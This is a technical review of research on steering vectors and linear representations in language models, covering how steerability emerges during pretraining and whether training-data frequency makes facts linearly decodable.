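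That doesn't show that entanglement is harmless. In the artificial data, the other features were equally strong on average with and without the target, so subtracting one average from the other tended to cancel them. Real examples are rarely so balanced. If the texts that show politeness are also longer and more cheerful, the vector will include length and cheerfulness. The artificial activations also had no later layers to produce an output, so the test could not measure side effects.

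### A readable direction may not change behaviour

All of these measures describe a single layer, but the effect of steering also depends on the layers above it. In the two-entry example, the same vector worked with one set of upper layers but not with another, even though d′ and the agreement at the steered layer were identical.

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, showed that the effect of a small push is approximately the product of three factors:

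change in the concept's probability ≈ σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv)

Jv is the change that the vector v causes in each token's logit, and r is 1 for tokens that express the concept and 0 for all others. The standard deviations σ and the correlation both weight each token by its current probability.

- **Capacity**, σ(Jv), is how strongly the push affects the output at all. Raising every logit by the same amount would leave the probabilities unchanged, so only uneven changes count.
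- **Responsiveness**, σ(r), depends on how likely the concept already is. If its tokens have a total probability P, it equals √(P(1 − P)), which is 0.5 when P is 0.5 but only about 0.03 when P is 0.001.
- **Alignment**, corr(r, Jv), is whether the push raises the concept's tokens rather than others.

The study tested 50 concepts in four models and compared cases in the top and bottom quarters of each factor. Low capacity cut the effect of steering by 84 per cent, and low responsiveness cut it by 95 per cent. When alignment was low, the steering vector could suppress the concept it was meant to strengthen.

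Two of the factors also help explain why a fixed vector is unreliable. The direction that best promotes a concept changes with the text. In most of the models, the best directions for the same concept in two different contexts had an average cosine below 0.2. Capacity was also concentrated in a small part of the space, typically equivalent to 23 to 47 directions, or about 1 per cent of the dimensions. This might explain why Braun and colleagues' seven kinds of prompt produced vectors that steered about equally well despite cosines as low as 0.07. Two vectors can be almost perpendicular overall and still have a similar component in the few directions that affect the output.

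Probes often miss those directions. A probe is trained to tell examples apart, whether or not the model uses the same information. When Shafran and Geva restricted probes to the 128 directions with the highest capacity, typical accuracy at detecting a concept fell only from 93.8 to 90.4 per cent, while the median steering score rose by between 17 per cent (Llama 3.1 8B) and 118 per cent (Gemma 2 9B). The unrestricted probes had relied partly on information that has little influence on what the model writes.

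Other studies have found the same gap between reading and steering. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that five families of factual concepts were present in a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B but were not aligned with the model's output, and steering them had no effect. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a truth probe into many smaller features and removed some of them from the model. Alignment with the probe was a poor guide to which features the model used. Removing features chosen by both alignment and activity changed the model's behaviour nearly three times as often as removing those chosen by alignment alone.

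A model can rely on a direction that is not useful for steering it. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) identified a readable direction linked to failures on medical questions. Erasing it lowered performance by 3.6 percentage points, so the model was using something in it, but adding a fixed vector did not correct the failures.

### Predicting success from the first few tokens

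Another approach is to start steering and watch what happens inside the model. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built ASTEER, a dataset of 1.42 million steered responses, for this purpose. It covers 150 concepts, 50 prompts, three models with 1.7 to 3 billion weights, and two kinds of steering vector at many strengths. A language model labelled each response as under-steered (the concept is missing), successful, or over-steered (the response is incoherent).

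Success rates ranged from 11 to 23 per cent, depending on the model and the kind of vector. These rates are averages over all strengths, including many far too weak or too strong, so they understate the success rate at a well-chosen strength. Surface features such as emojis or capital letters were harder to produce than broader ones such as a warning or a persona. The useful strengths for probe vectors were more than 20 times smaller in Llama 3.2 3B than in the other two models.

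The prediction works like this:

1. Generate the first few tokens with steering on.
2. Run the same tokens through the model with steering off.
3. Compare the two sets of activations at several layers. The measurements include how far steering moved each activation and how closely the movement follows the steering vector.
4. Give these measurements to a classifier, which predicts one of the three outcomes.

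Fan and colleagues scored the classifier with macro-F1, which gives the three outcomes equal weight and is 1 for perfect predictions. Random guessing would score about 0.33 at best. With mean-difference vectors, the classifier scored about 0.8 on concepts from its training data and about 0.72 on 30 new ones. The first two tokens supplied more than three quarters of the useful information, and the direction in which steering moved the activations mattered more than the distance. The classifier spotted over-steering most easily, but it mistook 20 to 37 per cent of successful cases for under-steering.

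This is useful for choosing a strength. By trying only the 20 most promising strengths for each prompt, Fan and colleagues achieved about 98 per cent of the success rate of a full search while generating about 11 per cent as many tokens. The classifier is more limited as an explanation of steerability, because its input includes the early part of the outcome it predicts. A model whose activations are badly distorted after two tokens is already heading towards an incoherent answer, whatever caused the distortion.

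### Where does the geometry come from?

All of these studies measured models after training had finished, so they can't show what gave a model its geometry. Bhattarai and Alhanai call their results correlational and note that an unknown third factor could produce both good separation and good steering. That factor could be training, but it could also be the choice of examples, since Braun and colleagues changed the agreement within a single model just by rewording the prompts.

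Similarities between models are just as ambiguous. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* scored concepts by how well a linear readout could distinguish them in a model's output space. Scores from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights predicted how well steering would work in Llama 8B, with a rank correlation of 0.85. Shared training data could explain this, as it could the similar dataset rankings that Tan and colleagues found. Alternatively, some concepts, such as which continent a place is on, may be easier for any language model to represent than others, such as whether a number is odd or even.

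Checkpoints from a single training run offer a better test, because the architecture, concept and examples can stay the same while the weights change. Separability also changes during pretraining.

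## When during pretraining does a model become steerable?

Published estimates of when a model becomes steerable differ by a factor of about 300. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (She, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that steering a 7-billion-parameter model towards anger had little effect until about 68 per cent of the way through pretraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) reports steering another model of that size towards malice after 0.22 per cent of pretraining. The two studies used different models and concepts. They also set the steering strength differently, which alone could account for much of the gap.

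### The Intervention Detector

She and colleagues worked mainly with Crystal, an open model from the LLM360 project. They call their procedure the Intervention Detector:

1. Save a checkpoint every 15,000 training steps.
2. Fine-tune each checkpoint briefly on dialogue.
3. Show it pairs of short scenarios, drawn from 1,500 that ChatGPT wrote. One scenario in each pair evokes the target emotion and the other evokes a different one. For happiness, the pair might be a compliment from a friend and a stranger who cuts in line. Each text ends by asking how intense the emotion is, and the researchers record the activation at the last token.
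4. At each layer, subtract one activation from the other, normalise the differences and find their first principal component, the direction along which they vary most. This is the steering vector v.
5. Measure how well v aligns with the activations h from new scenarios. The alignment score is the dot product h · v.
6. Add 40v to the activations in each of the top ten layers, let the model reply to a message, and have ChatGPT rate the emotion in the reply.

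The fine-tuning in step 2 was necessary because a base model continues a text instead of answering it. When the researchers typed an insult, the base model produced a notice about a new album by a New Zealand band. The fine-tuned model replied to the insult, but it thanked them for the compliment.

She and colleagues describe their study as the first to follow steerability over a whole training run. *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics* (2024) had already used steering vectors from pretraining checkpoints to control trustworthiness, but it did not establish when steering starts to work.

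### What changed in Crystal

Steering towards anger barely affected the ratings until 68 per cent of the way through training, when the effect rose sharply. Fear also became steerable fairly early. Surprise, disgust and sadness became steerable later, and steering towards them was still weak when training ended. The model could express anger at earlier checkpoints when prompted to, rather than steered.

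The alignment scores changed at about the same time. Before 48 per cent of pretraining was complete, the scores for anger looked like noise in every layer, but after 68 per cent they exceeded 0.8 in the upper layers. The first principal component also accounted for a growing share of the variation among the differences. Early in training it was no more important than the next few components, so no single direction described the emotion well.

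She and colleagues then tried to raise accuracy on four multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning. They built these vectors from questions paired with correct and incorrect answers. At early checkpoints, steering lowered accuracy. At late ones it raised accuracy, although on the two ARC tests of school science this happened only at the very end. The table shows how much of pretraining had passed when steering first helped, and when the alignment score showed its largest jump between neighbouring layers:

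| Test | Steering first raises accuracy | Largest jump between layers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 65% | 63% |
| RACE | 90% | 93% |
| ARC Easy | 98% | 100% |
| ARC Challenge | 99% | 99% |

She and colleagues suggest using the jump as an easily measured sign that a model is becoming steerable. The two columns match closely, but on three of the four tests both events fall in the last tenth of training. Any measure that grows throughout training will peak near the end, so only the OpenBookQA result provides much evidence for their suggestion.

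### Could the method explain the late start?

The biggest worry is the steering strength, because if activations change size during training, the same strength has a different relative size at each checkpoint. A push of length 40 is 40 per cent as long as an activation of length 100, but only 10 per cent as long as one of length 400. She et al. report that the strongest effects needed a strength of about 10 in Crystal and about 3 in Amber, another open 7-billion-weight model. They did not investigate why the two differed, and it is unclear how these figures fit with the strength of 40 that they used in all their experiments.

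If a steering strength of 40 was too high for the early checkpoints, the replies would have been garbled. ChatGPT rated only the intensity of the emotion, so a garbled reply could get the same low score as a calm one. Steering too strongly would also lower accuracy on the reasoning tests, as happened at the early checkpoints.

The sharp rise may also exaggerate how suddenly the model changed. Suppose an unsteered model has a logit gap of −6 between an angry reply and a calm one, and steering adds 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 to the gap at five successive checkpoints. Steering's effect on the gap grows steadily, but the probability of the angry reply goes from 0.2 per cent to 2, 12, 50 and 88 per cent. A plot of the probabilities alone would show little change over the first three checkpoints and then a sharp rise.

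Crystal's replies do seem to change only once steering passes a threshold. In CrystalChat, the finished chat model, adding a happiness vector to the top seven layers at strength 40 hardly changed its polite reply to an insult. When the vector was added to eleven layers at the same strength, the model wrote "I'm so happy that you like me!" A gradual improvement in the vectors could therefore have pushed the replies over a threshold at around 68 per cent.

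The rating scale adds a smaller bias. Every rating prompt included a steered reply from CrystalChat as an example of a perfect 10. This kept the scale consistent across checkpoints, but it also made the finished model's way of expressing anger the standard. An early checkpoint that expressed anger in short or clumsy sentences might have scored lower for its style.

The study measured how steerable each checkpoint was after a little fine-tuning, which complicates the result further. Every checkpoint received the same dialogue data, but later checkpoints may have learned more from it. The amount of fine-tuning is also uncertain. The researchers say they used a tenth of the dialogue data, which is about 46 million tokens, but the settings they list would cover only about half a million. When they raised and lowered the learning rate tenfold, the alignment scores on the reasoning tests still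 rose during pretraining. Fine-tuning is therefore unlikely to have caused the change in geometry, but they did not repeat the steering tests at those learning rates.

The 68 per cent figure comes from a single training run. In Amber, She and colleagues measured only the alignment scores for emotions, which rose much as they had in Crystal. They did not test whether steering Amber's checkpoints started to work at the same time.

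### Steering after 0.22 per cent of pretraining

Moskvoretskii and colleagues avoided several of these problems. They took 17 checkpoints from the pretraining of Olmo 3 7B and built vectors for four traits: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous. To avoid fine-tuning, they turned each test into a story for the base model to continue. For example, a prompt described a character called Alex as cruel or kind, then began a sentence about Alex finding a neighbour's wallet. Another language model graded the continuations from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. The researchers kept continuations that scored above 50 on both, then subtracted the average activation of the kind stories from that of the cruel ones.

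They also scaled the push to each checkpoint:

h′ = h + cμ(v / ‖v‖)

Here μ is the average length of the activations at the chosen layer of the model being steered. Dividing v by its length leaves only its direction, so c = 0.5 always adds a vector half as long as the average activation. The scaling matters because the average length varied widely over training, especially between early checkpoints.

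The first vectors the researchers could build, after about 13 billion tokens, already steered the model. Crystal's checkpoints are about 65 billion tokens apart, so this entire period would fall before its first one. Random vectors of the same length and vectors built from the same stories with shuffled labels had almost no effect. The real vectors had three to ten times as much effect as these controls. Vectors from the first 100 billion tokens also worked in the finished base model, although the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final vectors.

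Models may become steerable even earlier than the method can show, because it needs a model that can write coherent stories. But the steered text was often rough. At 21 billion tokens, one continuation advised Alex to kill his business competitors and scored 89.5 for evil, but only 61.6 for coherence. Average effects could also be modest. In the finished base model, the evil vector raised the average score on similar stories by 11.2 points from a baseline of 1.5. Steering towards sycophancy had a larger effect, in one case 42.5 points.

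The researchers repeated the study on Apertus, an open multilingual model with 8 billion parameters. Steering worked from its earliest public checkpoint, 1.4 per cent of the way through pretraining. But for the evil vector, they had to use c = 0.2 for checkpoints up to 4.2 trillion tokens, because c = 0.5 made the earliest ones incoherent. Later checkpoints stayed coherent at c = 0.5. If the researchers had used c = 0.5 throughout, they might have concluded that Apertus becomes steerable towards evil only after more than a quarter of its training.

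The same thing may have happened with Crystal, but confirming it would require a new test with several steering strengths at every checkpoint. In Apertus, a push of the same relative size did more damage early in training, so scaling by activation length isn't a complete solution.

### Readable directions that do not steer

The gap between reading a concept and steering with it, familiar from finished models, also appears during pretraining. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) tested six sizes of Pythia, from 160 million to 12 billion weights, at eight checkpoints each, using controlled questions with one designated answer. By step 1,000 of 143,000, a probe could read the relevant variable almost perfectly in every model, but the models' own answers improved much more slowly. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the 12-billion-weight model's score for telling right answers from wrong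 ones rose from 0.52 to 0.91, passing 0.9 only at the last checkpoint.

Xun then added the probe's direction to the activations at one layer. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model size and checkpoint, this had no detectable effect on the answer. In four others, all within the first 2,000 steps, it moved the answer the wrong way. Steering helped only in the largest model at step 8,000, and the effect was gone by step 16,000. Chance alone would produce about two effects this large in 48 tests, so the single success is weak evidence that steering works. The four failures are harder to attribute to chance because they are all in the same direction and all occur early in training.

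Pythia may still be steerable. Shafran and Geva found that probe directions are often poor for steering, so a better direction might have worked. The push also became relatively weaker during training. In the largest model, the typical component of an activation along the probe's direction grew from 0.038 to 2.16, so a push of length 1 went from about 26 times that component at the first checkpoint to less than half of it at the last. Xun tried several strengths and saw no response to any of them, which is evidence against the push simply being too weak. But in the two largest models, even a random push typically moved the answer score by about 0.03, more than the largest average effect of the probe's direction anywhere in the study, so an effect that small would be hard to detect.

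Xun found a weaker version of the same pattern in two sizes of OLMo 2. Xun also found that, in one public set of Pythia 2.8B checkpoints, files labelled as different training steps contained identical weights. Comparing these files would show no change even if the model had changed between those steps.

Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) also studied training checkpoints, in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* They split activations into many components and looked for the smallest set that could reconstruct the activations and the smallest set that could preserve the model's predictions. In seven models, including three from the Pythia family and one OLMo, reconstruction typically required 73 per cent of the components, while preserving predictions required only 6.6 per cent. This is a reason to be careful with She and colleagues' vectors,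 because the first principal component captures the largest variation among the differences, whether or not that variation affects the output.

An added vector can leave a detectable trace even in an untrained network. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave Olmo 3 32B nine numbered sentences and added a vector to the activations of one of them. They then asked the model which sentence it was, and trained a probe to identify the sentence from the activations. Guessing would be right 11 per cent of the time.

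| Stage of training | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 37% | not reported |
| 8.4 billion tokens | 98% | 11% |
| Finished base model | 99% | 90% |

The added vector was four times as long as a typical activation at every stage, so activation size does not explain the change. The vector affected the upper layers almost from the start, but the model needed more training to turn that effect into a correct answer. Unlike steering, this task asks the model to report something, but it shows that an added vector can affect the upper layers long before it has a useful effect on the output. The layer also mattered, as the finished model's accuracy fell from 90 to 38 per cent when Rubin and colleagues added the vector at layer 6 instead of layer 0. If the best layer changes during training, testing every checkpoint at the same layer could make a steerable one look unresponsive.

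### Does expression come before steering?

She et al. explain the gap between prompted and steered anger by how the model represents the concept. A prompt can bring out a concept however the model stores it, because the whole network processes the text. Adding a vector works only if the model has encoded the concept as a fairly consistent direction. The model might therefore learn to write angrily before it forms a usable direction for anger.

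*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar delay in a small artificial network. Each training example contained two subjects, each followed by an attribute, like "France, Paris, Churchill, British". The attributes were either both correct or both random. The network memorised the correct pairs within a few steps, but it developed a direction that separated true examples from false ones only later.

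The direction was useful to the network because a false first attribute meant that the second would be random too. The largest possible benefit, in bits per prediction, is

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

where ρ is the share of true examples. If half the examples are true, the benefit is 1 bit. If 99 per cent are true, as in the main experiments, it is only 0.08 bits. Training therefore rewarded the network much less for separating truth from falsehood than for learning the facts, which may be part of the reason for the delay.

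Large models also keep reorganising what they have learned. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compared Pythia checkpoints and found that detectors for grammatical categories replaced detectors for particular tokens, even after accuracy on the related tests had stopped improving. The directions available for steering can therefore still be changing when a model's behaviour appears to have settled.

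But the delay is not always long. Moskvoretskii and colleagues measured how often Olmo 3 expressed each trait when a prompt called for it. This share generally rose during pretraining, but it did not track the effect of steering, and vectors from checkpoints with low shares could steer as strongly as vectors from later checkpoints. Apertus was rarely humorous on request before its final checkpoint, yet steering it towards humour worked better than steering Olmo 3 did. These results show that a model can be steerable while it is still bad at following the prompt. The method can't detect whether a model is steerable before it can express a trait at all, because it builds each vector from successful examples.

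In Crystal, the explicit request for anger may also have been a stronger intervention than the added vector. A better vector or a better-chosen strength might shrink or eliminate the gap, so the gap is weak evidence that models in general learn to express a concept long before anyone can steer them towards it.

### Which concepts come first?

Both main studies found that some concepts became steerable earlier than others. In Olmo 3, the evil vector had reached its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, while steering towards humour still barely worked at the end of pretraining. In Crystal, anger and fear became steerable before sadness, surprise and disgust.

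The order in which emotions become steerable can depend partly on how researchers define the point at which steering starts to work. For example, steering towards two emotions might reach half of its final effect at the same checkpoint, but with final ratings of 8 and 3. The two emotions become steerable together if the threshold is half of the final effect, but the first becomes steerable well before the second if the threshold is a rating of 3. Sadness, surprise and disgust were both later and weaker in Crystal, so the choice of definition may have affected their place in the order.

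*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of threshold matters for ordinary skills too. The study followed 91 simple tasks, such as copying a word or naming a capital, through the training of OLMo, Pythia, Crystal and Amber models. When a task counted as learned once accuracy passed a fixed level, the models learned the tasks in a very similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. When the threshold was instead a share of each model's best accuracy, the order was no longer consistent.

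The large difference between evil and humour is less likely to depend on the threshold, because steering never increased humour much in Olmo 3. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that evil becomes steerable early because malice is common online and simple to express, while humour requires more skill with language. They didn't count how often either trait appears in the training data, so they couldn't separate the effect of how common a trait is from the effect of how hard it is to learn.

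## Does a concept's frequency in the training data decide whether it is represented linearly?

Malice may become steerable before humour because it is more common in the training data, but this explanation only works if frequency affects whether a model encodes a concept as a direction. The best evidence that it does comes from studies of facts, such as which city is a country's capital, because researchers can count how often the two names appear together. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) found that models represented a type of fact much more linearly if its facts were common in the training data. This finding does not explain why a model that only learns to predict the next token would encode anything as a direction.

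### What "linear" means

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) distinguishes three things researchers mean when they call a concept linear. One is that pairs of words that differ only in the concept, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman", differ by vectors that point the same way. Another is that a linear probe can read the concept. The third is that adding a vector changes the concept without changing others.

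They prove that these properties are connected in a model's last layer. The model turns the text so far into a final activation λ and has a vector γ for each word it could produce. A word's logit is the dot product of the two, so

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

If the differences for all male–female pairs point the same way, that shared direction works as a probe, because its dot product with λ gives the log odds for every pair, up to a scale factor. Adding a vector v to λ changes the log odds of "queen" over "king" by v · (γ(queen) − γ(king)). An ideal steering vector for gender therefore has a positive dot product with γ(queen) − γ(king) and a dot product of zero with differences unrelated to gender, such as the one between "king" and "King".

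The probing and steering directions don't have to be the same. Multiplying every γ by an invertible matrix and every λ by the inverse of its transpose leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so training to predict tokens doesn't fix the angles between concepts. Park and colleagues therefore measure angles in a way that makes concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently. In Llama 2 7B, the word pairs lined up far better than random pairs for 26 of the 27 concepts they tested. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part. When they added the male-to-female vector after "Long live the", the most likely next word changed from "king" to "queen".

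*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the perpendicular directions in this paper and a related one occur almost everywhere, even where they shouldn't. That makes perpendicularity weak evidence that a model has organised its concepts by meaning, but it doesn't explain the agreement among word pairs. A bigger limitation for steering is that the theorems cover only the last layer, while most steering methods act on the middle layers.

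### Why next-token training favours directions

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, start from a simplified picture of language:

1. Text reflects hidden yes-or-no concepts, such as "royal" and "female". Each token stands for one combination of them, so "queen" is both royal and female.
2. A context settles some concepts and leaves others open. "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles "royal" but leaves "female" open.
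3. To predict the next token, the model must learn how likely the open concepts are, given the settled ones.

Suppose the odds of female to male are always 1 to 3 when the context leaves gender open, whether or not the person is royal. In every such context, λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king)) and λ · (γ(woman) − γ(man)) must then both equal log(1/3), or about −1.1. The two difference vectors must therefore be identical, except in directions orthogonal to all of these activations. But real text rarely meets this condition, because the odds of female to male are different for nurses and generals.

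Jiang and colleagues therefore give a second argument, based on contexts that determine the concept's value, such as male or female. After "She is the country's", the probability of "king" should be almost zero. The formula that turns logits into probabilities can approach zero but never reach it, so training keeps pushing the logits of "king" and "queen" further apart. In a simplified version of this problem, gradient descent, the standard training procedure, turns the difference between the vectors of each word pair towards the direction that separates "he" contexts from "she" contexts by the widest margin. That direction is the same for every male–female pair, so the word differences end up parallel. If training also adjusts the context vectors, and they and the word differences start out perpendicular and equally long, the difference between the contexts lines up with the word differences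 too, so the same direction could be used both to detect the concept and to steer it.

The theorems cover one concept at a time and describe what training would approach if it went on forever. They also replace the network with a table that has a separate vector for each context. In simulations with three to seven concepts and randomly generated probabilities, the word differences had average cosines of at least 0.97, so the strict condition of constant odds was not necessary. In Llama 2 7B, the difference between French and Spanish versions of the same sentences aligned better with French–Spanish word pairs than with unrelated concepts, but much less closely than in the simulations.

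Another line of theory predicts the opposite. Most long contexts occur only once in the training data, so the model is trained on a single correct next token for each. According to *Structure Before Collapse* (2026), existing theory implies that training on such data eventually erases any relationship between tokens with related meanings. In the paper's artificial-language experiments, structure based on shared concepts appeared early and then disappeared. Real language models keep much of this structure, so the theory leaves out something about how they train.

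By the argument from gradient descent, common and rare concepts would both become linear with unlimited training. But real training stops, and a rare concept gets fewer updates before it does. In a proof about their small artificial network, Ravfogel and colleagues show how repetition could matter. The first training step links each subject to its correct attribute, because a correct pair pushes the weights the same way each time it appears. Examples with random attributes contribute almost nothing, because they push the weights in many different directions.

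### Fitting a linear map to a type of fact

Merullo and colleagues used a method from Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*. It tests whether a linear map can replace most of the computation that takes a model from a subject, such as France, to an object, such as Paris. For the relation "capital city", it works like this:

1. Give the model a prompt with a few countries and their capitals, followed by a question about France. Record s, the activation at the last token of "France" in a middle layer, and o, the final activation from which the model predicts "Paris".
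2. Compute the Jacobian, a table of how much each entry of o would change if each entry of s changed slightly.
3. Do this for eight countries. The average of the Jacobians is the matrix W, and the average of o − Ws is the vector b.
4. For a new country, compute βWs + b and convert the result into a token. The factor β is usually greater than 1, because W alone underestimates how much o changes.

The map's faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which it predicts the same token as the full model. A faithful map should therefore reproduce the model's mistakes too.

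Causality measures whether the map can be used to change the answer. To make the model answer "Rome" for France, the researchers take o′, the final activation for Italy, and add

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

to the activation for France. The edit succeeds if the model then answers "Rome". In a version with single numbers, suppose the map is o = 2s + 1. An activation of 3 gives 7, and to get 11 instead we would add (11 − 7)/2 = 2. In practice, the researchers use an approximate inverse that keeps only the strongest directions in W, because an exact one would amplify noise.

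Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations in GPT-J. Faithfulness exceeded 60 per cent for almost half of them. The model correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method they tried exceeded 6 per cent faithfulness on that relation. They suggested that there are too many possible names for the model to encode them linearly in one layer.

### Counting how often facts appear

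Merullo and colleagues considered a different explanation, that some facts are too rare in the training data to be represented linearly. They studied GPT-J (6 billion weights) and two OLMo models (1 billion and 7 billion), using 24 of the factual relations from Hernandez and colleagues. They left out the relation between landmarks and continents because 74 per cent of the answers were Antarctica. For OLMo, they tested eight checkpoints, from 41 billion to 2 trillion training tokens.

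The researchers searched OLMo's training data for about 10,000 subjects and objects, and counted a co-occurrence whenever both halves of a fact appeared in the same training sequence. A sequence can mention France and Paris without stating that Paris is the capital, but earlier work had found co-occurrence to be a good approximation for factual relations. Because they searched the data in training order, they knew how many co-occurrences each checkpoint had been trained on. For GPT-J, they could only count co-occurrences within whole documents, across the full dataset. In OLMo, the two ways of counting gave almost the same results.

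Merullo and colleagues relied mainly on causality, because faithfulness can be misleadingly high when an early checkpoint gives the same answer to everything. A relation's causality had a correlation of 0.82 with its average subject-object co-occurrence count, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subject alone and 0.59 for the object alone. How often the two appear together therefore seems to matter more than how common either is.

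Average causality exceeded 0.9 once a relation's facts had appeared about 1,000 times each in OLMo 7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo 1B. The smallest model needed the most repetitions, but three models are too few to establish a rule about size. In OLMo, the timing of the repetitions made little difference. Relations that had passed the threshold by the first checkpoint, after 41 billion tokens, were very likely to have good linear maps already. This suggests that longer pretraining matters mainly because each fact appears more often.

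The thresholds are not a sharp boundary. According to the paper's conclusion, linear maps don't form below them, but according to its abstract, they sometimes do. The results fit the abstract better. Stars and their constellations co-occurred only about 21 times on average, yet OLMo 7B still had a causality of 44 per cent for this relation. Its accuracy was 84 per cent with five examples in the prompt, so it had learned many of these facts without forming a reliable linear map for them.

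For most other relations, accuracy and causality rose together, and in the finished model they differed by 11 percentage points on average. Frequency may therefore encourage linear representation mostly by helping the model learn the facts. However, causality correlated more strongly with co-occurrence than with accuracy (0.82 against 0.74), and in some relations causality rose before accuracy. At one point in training, causality for foods and their countries of origin was 65 per cent when accuracy was 42 per cent.

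### Inferring a closed model's training data

If frequent facts produce better linear maps, a map's quality should be a clue to what a model was trained on. This could be useful when developers publish a model's weights but not its training data. Merullo and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to estimate how often a term occurs in the training data. Its inputs were the map's faithfulness and causality, and the probability and accuracy of the model's own answers. They then applied a predictor trained on one model to another, adjusting for the number of tokens each model was trained on.

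An estimate counted as correct if it was within a factor of ten of the true number. The table shows the percentage of correct estimates for relations that the predictor had not seen:

| Information used | Object, in GPT-J | Object, in OLMo | Pair, in GPT-J | Pair, in OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-map scores and the model's answers | 65 | 49 | 76 | 68 |
| The model's answers only | 42 | 41 | 66 | 60 |
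| Average frequency | 31 | 41 | 57 | 67 |

The linear maps helped most with predicting the frequency of objects in GPT-J. For pairs in OLMo, they were no better than guessing the average. Individual estimates can be far off. For "Princess Diana", the predictor estimated 5,826 occurrences from the fact that she was Prince William's mother, but 131 from the fact that she was Prince Harry's mother. The true number was 27,094. The method might show roughly how common a topic was in a closed dataset, but it can't show whether the dataset contained a particular document.

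### Do the results hold up in a newer model?

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, fitted the same kind of map to 28 relations in Olmo 3 7B. Faithfulness had a rank correlation of 0.46 with co-occurrence and 0.57 with the frequency of the object. Both figures are well below Merullo and colleagues' 0.82, but they aren't directly comparable, because Merullo and colleagues measured causality and used an ordinary correlation. The newer results support a link with frequency, but not the idea that co-occurrence matters most.

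A measure that doesn't use the relation predicted faithfulness better. Rohweder and colleagues gave the model a prompt such as "France is known for" and used a linear approximation to estimate which words the activation for France made more likely. They then checked how high the model's answer to the real question, such as "Paris", ranked among those words. Across the 28 relations, the rank correlation with faithfulness was 0.74, and in six other models it was between 0.43 and 0.69. They conclude that linearity depends on salience, meaning how strongly the model associates the subject with the answer. This explanation may be compatible with one based on frequency, since Paris could be salient because the model often saw it together with France.

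The number of possible answers also matters. A map can succeed by elimination when there are only a few, as with the gender of a name. For people's mothers and fathers, which have hundreds of possible answers, faithfulness was only 7 per cent. This supports the explanation Hernandez and colleagues gave for chief executives.

Some of the differences between relations come from scoring, because the standard method checks only the first token of an answer. For people's universities, the model's first token was "University" in 54 of 91 cases, which a map can predict without identifying the university. Two relations about years initially had perfect faithfulness because both the map and the model predicted a space before the number. Correcting this raised the correlation with salience from 0.42 to 0.74. Since two relations changed the result that much, a correlation across the 24 relations that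 Merullo and colleagues used could be just as sensitive to scoring.

Rohweder and colleagues compared countries within the same relation, which avoids differences in difficulty between relations. They tested the map for capital cities on 22 countries whose capitals the model knew. It was right for 7 of the 9 countries in the original dataset but only 5 of the 13 others, which are rarer in text. The map for largest cities had the same scores. The gap is consistent with a frequency effect, but with so few countries it could also be due to chance.

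It's also unclear which occurrences to count. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied the map for each relation to the subjects of all the others. Some maps were more than 70 per cent accurate on relations they were not fitted to. They conclude that the maps extract broad properties, such as the country something belongs to, rather than specific relations. The quality of a map from foods to their countries of origin might then depend partly on text about capitals, which a count of foods and countries would miss.

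### Does frequency also make a concept steerable?

The results for facts are relevant to steering because the causality test changes a model's answer by adding a vector to its activations. But that vector depends on both the current answer and the desired one, so changing "Paris" to "Rome" requires a different vector from changing "Madrid" to "Rome". Methods such as CAA use the same vector for every input. When Hernandez and colleagues replaced the linear map with one fixed vector per relation, the fixed vector reproduced the model's answers much less often. A relation can therefore have a good linear map without having a good steering vector.

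Behaviours are also harder to count than facts. When Merullo and colleagues added eight commonsense relations, the correlation with co-occurrence was only 0.42. One of these relations links tasks to the people who do them, but only a small part of what a model learns about historians comes from texts that contain both "researching history" and "historian". Honesty is even harder to count because most honest writing never mentions it.

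Abstract properties can still be represented linearly. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (Valer, Gresele and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a linear probe could predict how a model would classify a sentence, using activations from the sentence alone. The probe worked well for tense and truthfulness, but its error varied between models. For tense, the error was about 0.02 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Gemma 2 2B, where 0 is a perfect match. The models differ in size as well as training, so the comparison can't show what caused the gap. Llama was also poor at recognising subjective statements, yet a probe could approximately predict its wrong answers. A concept's frequency in the training data may therefore fail to predict whether a model represents it linearly, even if it predicts how well the model recognises it.

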